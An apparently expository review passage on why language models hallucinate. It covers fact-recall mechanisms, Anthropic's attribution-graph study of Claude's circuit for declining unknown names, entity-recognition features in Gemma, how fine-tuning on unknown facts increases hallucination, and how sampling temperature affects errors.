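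The link to hallucination comes from a third experiment, in which Gemma 2B-IT, a model with about 2 billion parameters, summarised long texts and a separate program scored each summary for faithfulness. The researchers report that they could reliably predict these scores from the features active while the model processed the source text, before it wrote anything. This is a correlation, and some texts may be hard to summarise for reasons that also activate many features. Changing the features and measuring the effect on summaries would be a better test of whether they cause unfaithfulness.

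### Whether an intervention shows where a fact is stored

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) argued that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts. It relied on causal tracing, which *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes as three runs of a model. In the first, the model receives "Beats Music is owned by" unaltered and predicts "Apple". In the second, noise added to the subject makes "Apple" less probable. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector from the first run. If "Apple" becomes probable again, that vector matters to the answer. The 2022 paper then rewrote facts by changing feed-forward weights, and the changes worked best in the middle layers.

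*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that a successful edit does not show that the edited part is necessary or the best place to make the change. According to Geva and colleagues, the same work showed that changing weights elsewhere can also alter a fact. The tracing step has a similar problem. A restored vector contains the results of all the layers before it, so restoring it shows that the information has reached that point, but not where the model stores it.

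The objection is serious for claims about storage, but it matters less for the three-step account, which mainly describes how information moves. Blocking attention tests that movement directly. Geva and colleagues also found evidence against a single store. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked the subject to the answer.

Where a model stores facts may also depend on its architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Yu and colleagues diagnosed errors from feed-forward outputs alone, so their method might misclassify errors in Qwen models.

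The main evidence for the three steps and the two types of failure comes from open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the experiments with scrambled text and summaries also used open models of that size. The work on H-Neurons and commitment failure included open models of 70 billion parameters or more, but the independent test of H-Neurons did not. These interventions require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't make them in commercial models.

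### Recall in the largest models

Researchers can still study recall failures in commercial models through the models' answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to the answer. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, including two in the reverse direction.

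GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they didn't write out their reasoning first. They had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, yet the gap in recall between the two often exceeded 25 percentage points. So many errors on rare facts may be failures of recall rather than gaps in what the model learned.

However, the standard for counting a fact as known was stricter than the standard for counting it as encoded. A model had to pass all four questions for a fact to count as known, but only one of two tests for it to count as encoded. If it had an independent 93% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four only 75% of the time. The original passage might also help a model guess an answer it had never stored.

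The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except when they could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. But a model that sees "Daphne Barrington" among the options can recall her film from her name, which is the direction it learned, and match the film to the question. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model has stored the reverse link.

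When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. It may work the same way as the list of options, since a model that writes down a possible name can then check what it recalls about that person.

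## Michael Batkin and the circuit that decides whether to answer

A model that can't recall a fact can still avoid a false statement by declining to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mechanism that makes this choice in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model from October 2024.

Michael Batkin is a made-up name. When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays and told it to answer in one word, it apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure by that name. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

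The researchers also gave the model the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual format of a conversation between a human and an assistant. This time it wrote "Pickleball" and described the game. Pretraining favours this guess, as it favours guessing a stranger's birthday, because the name of a sport almost always follows these words. Something about the conversation format therefore leads the model to abstain.

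### Features and attribution graphs

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Researchers therefore describe a model's activity in terms of features, using tools such as the sparse autoencoders from the experiments on noise. To make an autoencoder rebuild each vector from only a few features, training minimises

loss = (distance between the vector and its reconstruction)² + λ × (number of active features)

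where λ controls how strongly training favours using few features. Researchers name each feature after reading the passages of text that activate it.

Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It reproduces the output of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of rebuilding the model's vectors. They substituted these features for the neurons to build a replacement model that is easier to follow. This replacement model keeps the original attention weights and includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

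An attribution graph is a diagram of how the replacement model processes one prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its links show how much each feature raises or lowers the activity of other features or the score of an output token. The researchers remove weak links and manually group features with similar meanings. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in that model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

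The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and acknowledge that the selection is biased.

### A default of declining

The graph for the Batkin question traces the first token of the apology. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant also activate "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it has too little information. These features therefore push the model towards declining from the start of any such conversation.

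The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which further strengthen the "can't answer" features. The combined effect outweighs that of the features that favour naming a sport, so the model outputs an apology.

"Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which were inactive or weaker on this prompt than on the Batkin one. The features for Jordan and the general features for naming a sport then both promote the output "Basketball".

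The table illustrates the balance with invented numbers. In this example, the model declines when the total is above zero. The table also includes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher.

| Input to the "can't answer" features | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| "Unknown name" features | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| "Known entity" and "known answer" features | 0 | −8 | −5 |
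| Total | +5 | −5 | −1 |
| Result | Declines | Answers | Answers |

If this account is right, strengthening the "known answer" features should make the model answer questions about Batkin. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened them, the model named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that such interventions made the model claim "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

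Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer a question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts, relative to their normal activity, to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Such large changes show that the features can control whether the model answers, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute at normal strength.

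### A paper that Karpathy did not write

The same circuit can also fail without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for one paper by Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field, deep learning, that he did not co-write. When they asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, Claude said it could not confidently name a paper.

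None of the identified "known answer" features were active on the question about Batson, and activating them made the model invent a paper. Several of these features were active on the question about Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly raised the activity of the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and eventually the model declined to answer. With the table's invented numbers, halving Karpathy's −5 would change his total from −1 to +1.5.

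This is good causal evidence that the "known answer" features kept the model from abstaining on this prompt. The evidence about what activated them is weaker. Suppressing them also made the model hesitate about Jordan, where its answer was right, so the intervention can't distinguish cases where the features should be active from cases where they shouldn't. The researchers infer from the comparison with less familiar names that recognising Karpathy's name activated the features, which is plausible but based on one prompt.

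Anthropic describes such misfires as cases in which Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example is slightly different, because the model had evidently learned that he works on deep learning, which made its guess plausible, but lacked a specific fact about him. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects anything deeper than familiarity with names.

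The misfire may help explain why models invent references even though few titles are singletons. Researchers' names appear on many pages, so a model can easily recognise an author without having learned what that author has published.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

The Anthropic study builds on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues experimented on three open models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete sentences about each one's attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

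They then ran sparse autoencoders on the vector at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score for detecting unknown entities:

score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 for detecting unknown entities. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting known entities. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded features that were often active on random text.

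The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" ones less often, as expected.

To test whether these features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat version of each model and steered it, meaning that they added a multiple of a feature to its running vector:

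new vector = old vector + α × feature

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" feature only slightly reduced how often the model declined. In one example, it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

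The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own running vector, so they might have disrupted the model in a general way. To check for this, the researchers compared them with randomly chosen features at the same strength. In another test, they added nothing to the running vector and instead altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the direction of the "unknown" feature. The model then declined far less often, which is strong evidence that the direction matters for abstention in that model.

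The same features also affect recall. In the smaller Gemma model, some attention heads, such as head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20, move a subject's attributes to the last token of the prompt. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this weight even for a known name, while adding the "known" feature increased it. Activating the "unknown" feature for a name the model has learned could therefore make facts about it harder to retrieve.

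### A mechanism from before fine-tuning

Ferrando and colleagues selected their features by studying the Gemma 2 base model, using autoencoders trained on that model with ordinary pretraining text. Yet the same features control whether the chat model declines to answer, a behaviour that developers had trained partly through fine-tuning on examples of declining. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reused an existing way of recognising names instead of building a new one.

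This explanation is consistent with the Batkin experiments. Pretraining rewards a model for distinguishing names it can complete with facts from names it can't, but not for saying "I don't know". Fine-tuning could connect unfamiliar names to an apology. However, the researchers compared only the finished base and chat models. Testing the features in versions saved during fine-tuning would show whether the connection forms then.

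A model's answers may not match what these features detect. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Its answers tended towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature to questions about known entities moved the answer towards "No", but adding the "known" feature to questions about unknown entities had only a slight effect.

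A model that recognises a name may still not know the specific fact it is asked for. Under the study's definition, a film counted as known even if the model got two of its attributes right and all the others wrong. The study excluded entities for which the model got exactly one attribute right, although errors like the one about Karpathy may be especially common among them.

The researchers also looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers directly. They used Gemma 2B, from the previous generation, and excluded questions it declined to answer. They found one feature, which responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation", that tends to be more active before wrong answers. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore has some internal signal of its errors, even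 when it goes on to answer.

### Saying "I don't know" in character

Features that favour "I don't know" can respond to things other than missing knowledge. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) described an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told "You are a preschool student" and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, or when told it was a graduate student, it gave the correct answer, 3√3.

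The attribution graph suggests that features for speaking as a child activate the pathway to "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributes. The feature was also active for the graduate student, so it did not prevent an answer on its own. It was inactive when the "preschool student" was asked for the square root of 25 and answered. Strengthening it on that question made "I don't know" more probable.

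The result is a reason not to treat activity in these features as a measure of what a model has learned. But the analysis rests on a single graph, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Later tests in open models

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested a simpler way of controlling abstention. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. They ran 64 pairs through Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and computed a direction at each layer:

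direction = average vector for fictional names − average vector for real names

They scaled this direction to a standard length, then added it to, or subtracted it from, the model's running vector. In some middle layers, adding it made the model abstain more often and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random directions had no such effect. These results agree with the steering results in Gemma, though this experiment used different models, different names and no autoencoder.

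Adding the direction also made the model abstain more often on questions about real names, so it raises abstention in general rather than only improving the model's judgement. The researchers computed similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Each direction also affected abstention on the other two kinds of question, and the researchers conclude that the three share a component. Claude's "can't answer" features may be similarly general, since they are active both when Claude lacks information and when it disputes a premise.

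Whether a model declines to answer a question about an unfamiliar name also depends on which attribute the question asks for. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on invented subjects and 15 such attributes, called relations. A relation is linear to the extent that one fixed calculation turns the vector for any subject into the vector for its answer. The models invented answers more often when a relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A possible reason is that the model can apply the calculation to a name it has never seen and still get a plausible answer. The correlations don't establish this and leave much of the variation unexplained, but they suggest that an unfamiliar name is not always enough to make a model abstain.

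The language of the question seems to matter less for recognition. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether models recognise a name by asking them for specific facts that are hard to guess. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese for 240 names, no group's recognition rate changed by more than 0.04, although they also mention shifts of up to about 0.14 for little-known people with Chinese names. The test measures only answers, so it doesn't show whether the same features are active in both languages.

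### Abstention that comes too late

Research on a wider range of open models gives a different picture from Claude's default of declining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters from five families. For each question, they measured the model's preference just before it wrote the first token:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

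A margin of zero or more favours answering. Its sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The questions came from three collections, and some had no definite answer or were missing their supporting text. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it still favoured answering 27% of them. This share ranged from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

To find which components produce the margin, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward block. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure on all the gates, first to open and then to close. They call the components whose gates resisted this pressure the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which typically contains about 5% of all components. They report that components in earlier layers build up a bias towards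 answering and those in later layers push back towards abstention, often too weakly.

In Claude, by contrast, the tendency to abstain is active by default, and a familiar name suppresses it. Both accounts may be right about their own models. The questions also differ, since many that Nguyen and colleagues used are unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. Such a question could contain only familiar names, and recognizing them would not prevent a false answer.

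The label "abstention-promoting" may also be misleading. The method gives a component this label if training keeps its gate closed. According to the paper's derivation, this tends to happen when the component favours answering more strongly on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Such a component makes the two kinds of question harder to separate, and may not promote abstention at all. This could explain why amplifying these components up to 1,000-fold hardly reduced false answers. By contrast, amplifying the "commitment-promoting" components 10-fold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions.

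There is better evidence that the models fail to use information they already have. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of the circuit's components to decide whether the model should answer or abstain. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the sign of the margin, and it wrongly abstained less than half as often. The method also improved decisions in models with 27 billion to 35 billion parameters. None of these experiments measured the internal activity of a current frontier model, so it is unknown whether the largest assistants decline by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to, or start with a preference for answering.

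## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Instruction tuning may be one source of a preference for answering. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that some of its question-and-response pairs teach a model to hallucinate. If the model learned the answer in pretraining, the pair teaches it to state a stored fact, but otherwise it learns to give a specific answer without a stored fact to base it on.

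The people who write the responses can't easily tell these cases apart, because they don't know what the model learned in pretraining. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) had already pointed out that a person demonstrating a task may know more than the model, which makes the model overconfident when it imitates them, or less, which makes it underconfident. The BBC summaries had a similar fault because the journalists knew things that were not in the articles. According to The Decoder, Schulman also expected a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's answers to learn to hallucinate more. This follows from his argument if ChatGPT knows facts that the smaller model doesn't.

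### Four grades of knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S, using short questions based on facts from Wikidata.

The researchers first had to find out which facts the model had already learned. They asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they collected one answer generated by always taking the most probable token, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four grades.

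| Grade | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | It is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | It is never right, but a random answer sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
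| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" grade seems reliable, because the model answered no more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, whichever grade it was fine-tuned on.

### Learning the unknown examples

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown examples. Each run made 50 passes through its training set, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. No subject or answer in the training set appeared in the test, so the model had to answer test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant mostly that the model was missing questions it could previously answer.

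The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. When half the training examples were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% if the researchers stopped training at the peak and 38.8% after 50 passes.

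A mixture with more unknown examples also has fewer known ones, which might explain the lower accuracy. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples from each mixture and trained on the rest. When they stopped training early, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained on the full mixtures did worse than the models trained without the unknown examples, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples. So the unknown examples did little harm until the model learned them.

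Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relationship with a straight-line formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown

where "known" and "unknown" are the examples of each kind that the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For a fully learned half-and-half mixture, it gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%, compared with the measured 38.8%. For a training set of only unknown examples, it gives 28.6%, compared with 25.8%. The damage therefore grew faster at high shares of unknown examples than a straight line suggests.

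Stopping early prevents most of the damage in this experiment, but it is harder to do with an assistant because developers fine-tune assistants on many tasks at once, and the best time to stop may differ between tasks.

### The value of "maybe known" examples

To test whether highly known examples are the best training material, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one grade at a time and compared the results with those for a natural mixture of all four. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

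| Training examples | All questions, stopped early | All questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, after 50 passes | Maybe known questions, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 60.1 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 59.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 52.9 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 67.6 |

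The maybe known examples gave the best overall result and caused little damage even after 50 passes. Most of their advantage came from maybe known test questions, which the model could answer with some prompts but not others. Training on such examples may make recall more reliable, whereas highly known facts leave little to improve. Training on unknown examples did the most damage. After 50 passes, the model failed on 44% of the questions it had originally answered correctly with every prompt.

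### What a model falls back on

Accuracy on known facts doesn't directly test Schulman's hypothesis, which concerns what a model does when it lacks the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They argue that when a model can't connect a training question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best guess that ignores the question is

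P = the distribution with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples

With the usual loss, the model's best "blind guess" on unfamiliar fine-tuning examples matches how often each answer occurs among them. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would later give the same guess when asked unfamiliar questions.

They first tested the prediction on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers A, B, C and D were equally common. In another, the answers to familiar questions were evenly spread, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over all four letters, and those from the model trained on the second approached half B and half C. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

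They then fine-tuned three models on trivia questions. The first trained on the correct answer to every question and gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second trained on "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions and abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

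This is strong causal evidence, because the three training sets differed only in their answers. The third model also shows that abstentions have to be paired with the questions that the particular model can't answer, perhaps because fine-tuning can then connect an existing signal of unfamiliarity to an apology, as the Gemma experiments suggest. When Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the fallback depended on how they rewarded abstention. Their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions and leaves open what happens when a model has learned something about the subject, as Claude had about Karpathy.

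Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the half of a training set that the model did not know with "I don't know". After 50 training passes, the model answered 55.6% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table converts these figures to shares of all questions.

| Answers to the unknown training examples | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
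| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed about two thirds of the false answers and cost about four percentage points of correct ones.

### A plateau, then knowledge and false confidence

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why learning new facts damages old ones. They trained a small model, with 44 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They then tested it on the same people in new wording, so that it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences.

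The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its loss then stayed level for a long time, at the lowest value it could reach without learning anything about individuals. The model began to connect people with their facts only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people, and the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

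During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the point where the answer begins. Until these patterns form, corrections from wrong answers hardly reach the name, so learning is slow. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by copying the attention patterns of a model that had passed the plateau into a new model, which then trained without a plateau.

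The researchers tested the model on people who were not in its training data. Once the model started to learn facts about individuals, it also gave confident, wrong answers about these strangers. As with an unlisted birthday, such answers have a higher loss than spreading the probability evenly, but the training text never mentioned the strangers, so no loss on them could correct the confidence. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned about, so some sign of unfamiliarity remained.

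The researchers then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people, and did not occur when the researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the original people again. Mixing biographies of the original people into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

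Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the model's mechanism for looking up facts was intact. A tiny network with one feed-forward layer and no attention showed the same kind of damage to stored facts. They conclude that storing new facts corrupts old ones in the feed-forward blocks. Their experiment is much simpler than real fine-tuning, and the timing differs from that in PaLM 2-S, where accuracy fell as the model learned the unknown examples rather than before.

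### Habit or interference

There are two explanations for the errors that follow fine-tuning on unknown facts. One is that the model learns to guess, writing a plausible answer without using what it has stored. The other is interference, in which the changes that store a new fact disturb facts already stored.

Gekhman and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model the habit of guessing. Fine-tuning on unknown answers to questions such as "Where is X located?" also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from the training set, such as "Who founded Y?". Accuracy on these fell by at most 6 percentage points, compared with up to 14 for the kinds in the training set. But learning new facts might also interfere with what the model knows about other kinds of question, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate forgetting from other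 causes. Their relabelling experiment can't separate guessing from interference either, because replacing an unknown answer with "I don't know" removes both the training to guess and the new fact.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between the explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the earlier experiment on two Qwen models and one Llama model, using only highly known and unknown facts, and measured accuracy on other highly known facts left out of training. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. They next restricted fine-tuning to some of the model's parameters.

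| Parameters that fine-tuning could change | Training facts | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on the facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | Known and unknown | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | Known and unknown | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All | Known only | Not applicable | 95.8% |

The model in the third row was trained on the same unknown answers as the first two. It learned to answer in the required format, but it did not store the new facts and lost few old ones. This is evidence against the idea that training on unknown answers is enough to make a model fail to use the facts it has stored. It is also consistent with the evidence that the damage occurs in the feed-forward blocks.

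In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the lifelike names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4. The model learned the same number of facts in both cases, so a shortage of storage space can't explain the damage.

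They also tried names between these extremes, with 10,000 new facts each time. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for the invented names were to its vectors for real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (1 = same direction) | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
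| Recombined names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which a name's vector retrieves its answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece changes its answer for Milan by

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan = push towards "Greece" × similarity of Bergadena and Milan

If enough of these changes accumulate, the model becomes more likely to answer "Greece" than "Italy". According to the theory, the risk of this rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old fact.

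This explains the order of the rows in the table, but it fits the results less well when the number of facts also changes. For a million random identifiers, the product is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 recombined names, it can't exceed 10,000, because similarity is at most 1. The theory therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused less in the experiment. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and their similarity figures may include something common to all names that doesn't affect recall.

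The experiment with names also does not rule out the possibility that the model learned a habit of guessing, because it could learn to guess about strange identifiers without doing the same for Milan. The attention-only result and a measurement of the vectors for real places together provide stronger evidence for interference. Those vectors moved about twice as far from their original directions when the model learned lifelike names as when it learned random identifiers.

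Habit and interference probably explain different errors. Kang et al. tested questions the model couldn't answer before fine-tuning and found that the training labels determined whether it guessed or abstained, which supports the habit explanation. Zucchet et al. and Kaplan et al. measured the loss of facts the model could previously recall, and their results support interference. A developer may need to address both, since teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions doesn't by itself protect the facts it has stored.

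Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of old facts by adding a second term to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the new examples + difference from an earlier copy's probabilities

The earlier copy had trained for one pass on known facts only. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it.

### Realistic data and larger models

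The effect might be smaller in practice, because instruction data rarely consists of isolated facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses, its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below its level before fine-tuning. This comparison is more relevant to a developer than the 7.4-point gap from the highest accuracy in any of the runs. With the penalty, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the starting level.

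*Stick to What You Know* (2026) summarises controlled experiments that found more hallucination after fine-tuning on unknown facts, whether in short answers, longer texts or individual claims within instruction data. Gekhman and colleagues describe a model that became less factual after fine-tuning on texts written with the help of retrieval. The retrieved material probably contained facts new to the model, so text that is more informative to a reader can be worse for training.

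There is less agreement about the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning new facts weakens attention to the important names in a question, and that using known examples near the end of training restores it. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found stable attention in their small model. The 2025 study also finds that the harm depends more on how unfamiliar one type of knowledge is than on the overall share of unknown examples. A small group of entirely unfamiliar examples could therefore cause harm even if the rest of the training set is familiar.

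None of these experiments establishes the effect at frontier scale. Gekhman, Kang, Zucchet, Kaplan and their colleagues fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, apart from PaLM 2-S. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 matched its instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining. This shows that at least one large developer took the risk seriously, but not how large the risk is. A larger model has usually stored more facts, so fewer fine-tuning examples should be unknown to it. Testing whether each unknown example also does less damage in a larger model would require repeating the controlled comparison at that scale.

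## Random word choice and errors that build on earlier errors

Training and fine-tuning set a model's probabilities, but a separate decoding rule determines which token the system writes. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead picks a token at random according to the probabilities.

Developers usually control the randomness with two settings. One is temperature, T, which divides the score z that the model gives each token before the scores become probabilities. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the standard formula:

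pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one gives more weight to the most probable tokens, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. In top-p sampling, the system keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen value, p, and samples only from those.

### What lower randomness changes

Suppose a question has three possible answers of one token each, A, B and C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing the scores by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

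| Decoding rule | A | B | C | Chance of error if A is right | Chance of error if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 40% | 70% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 22% | 80% |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its top answer more often, which reduces errors if that answer is right and increases them if it is wrong. Greedy decoding always gives the top answer.

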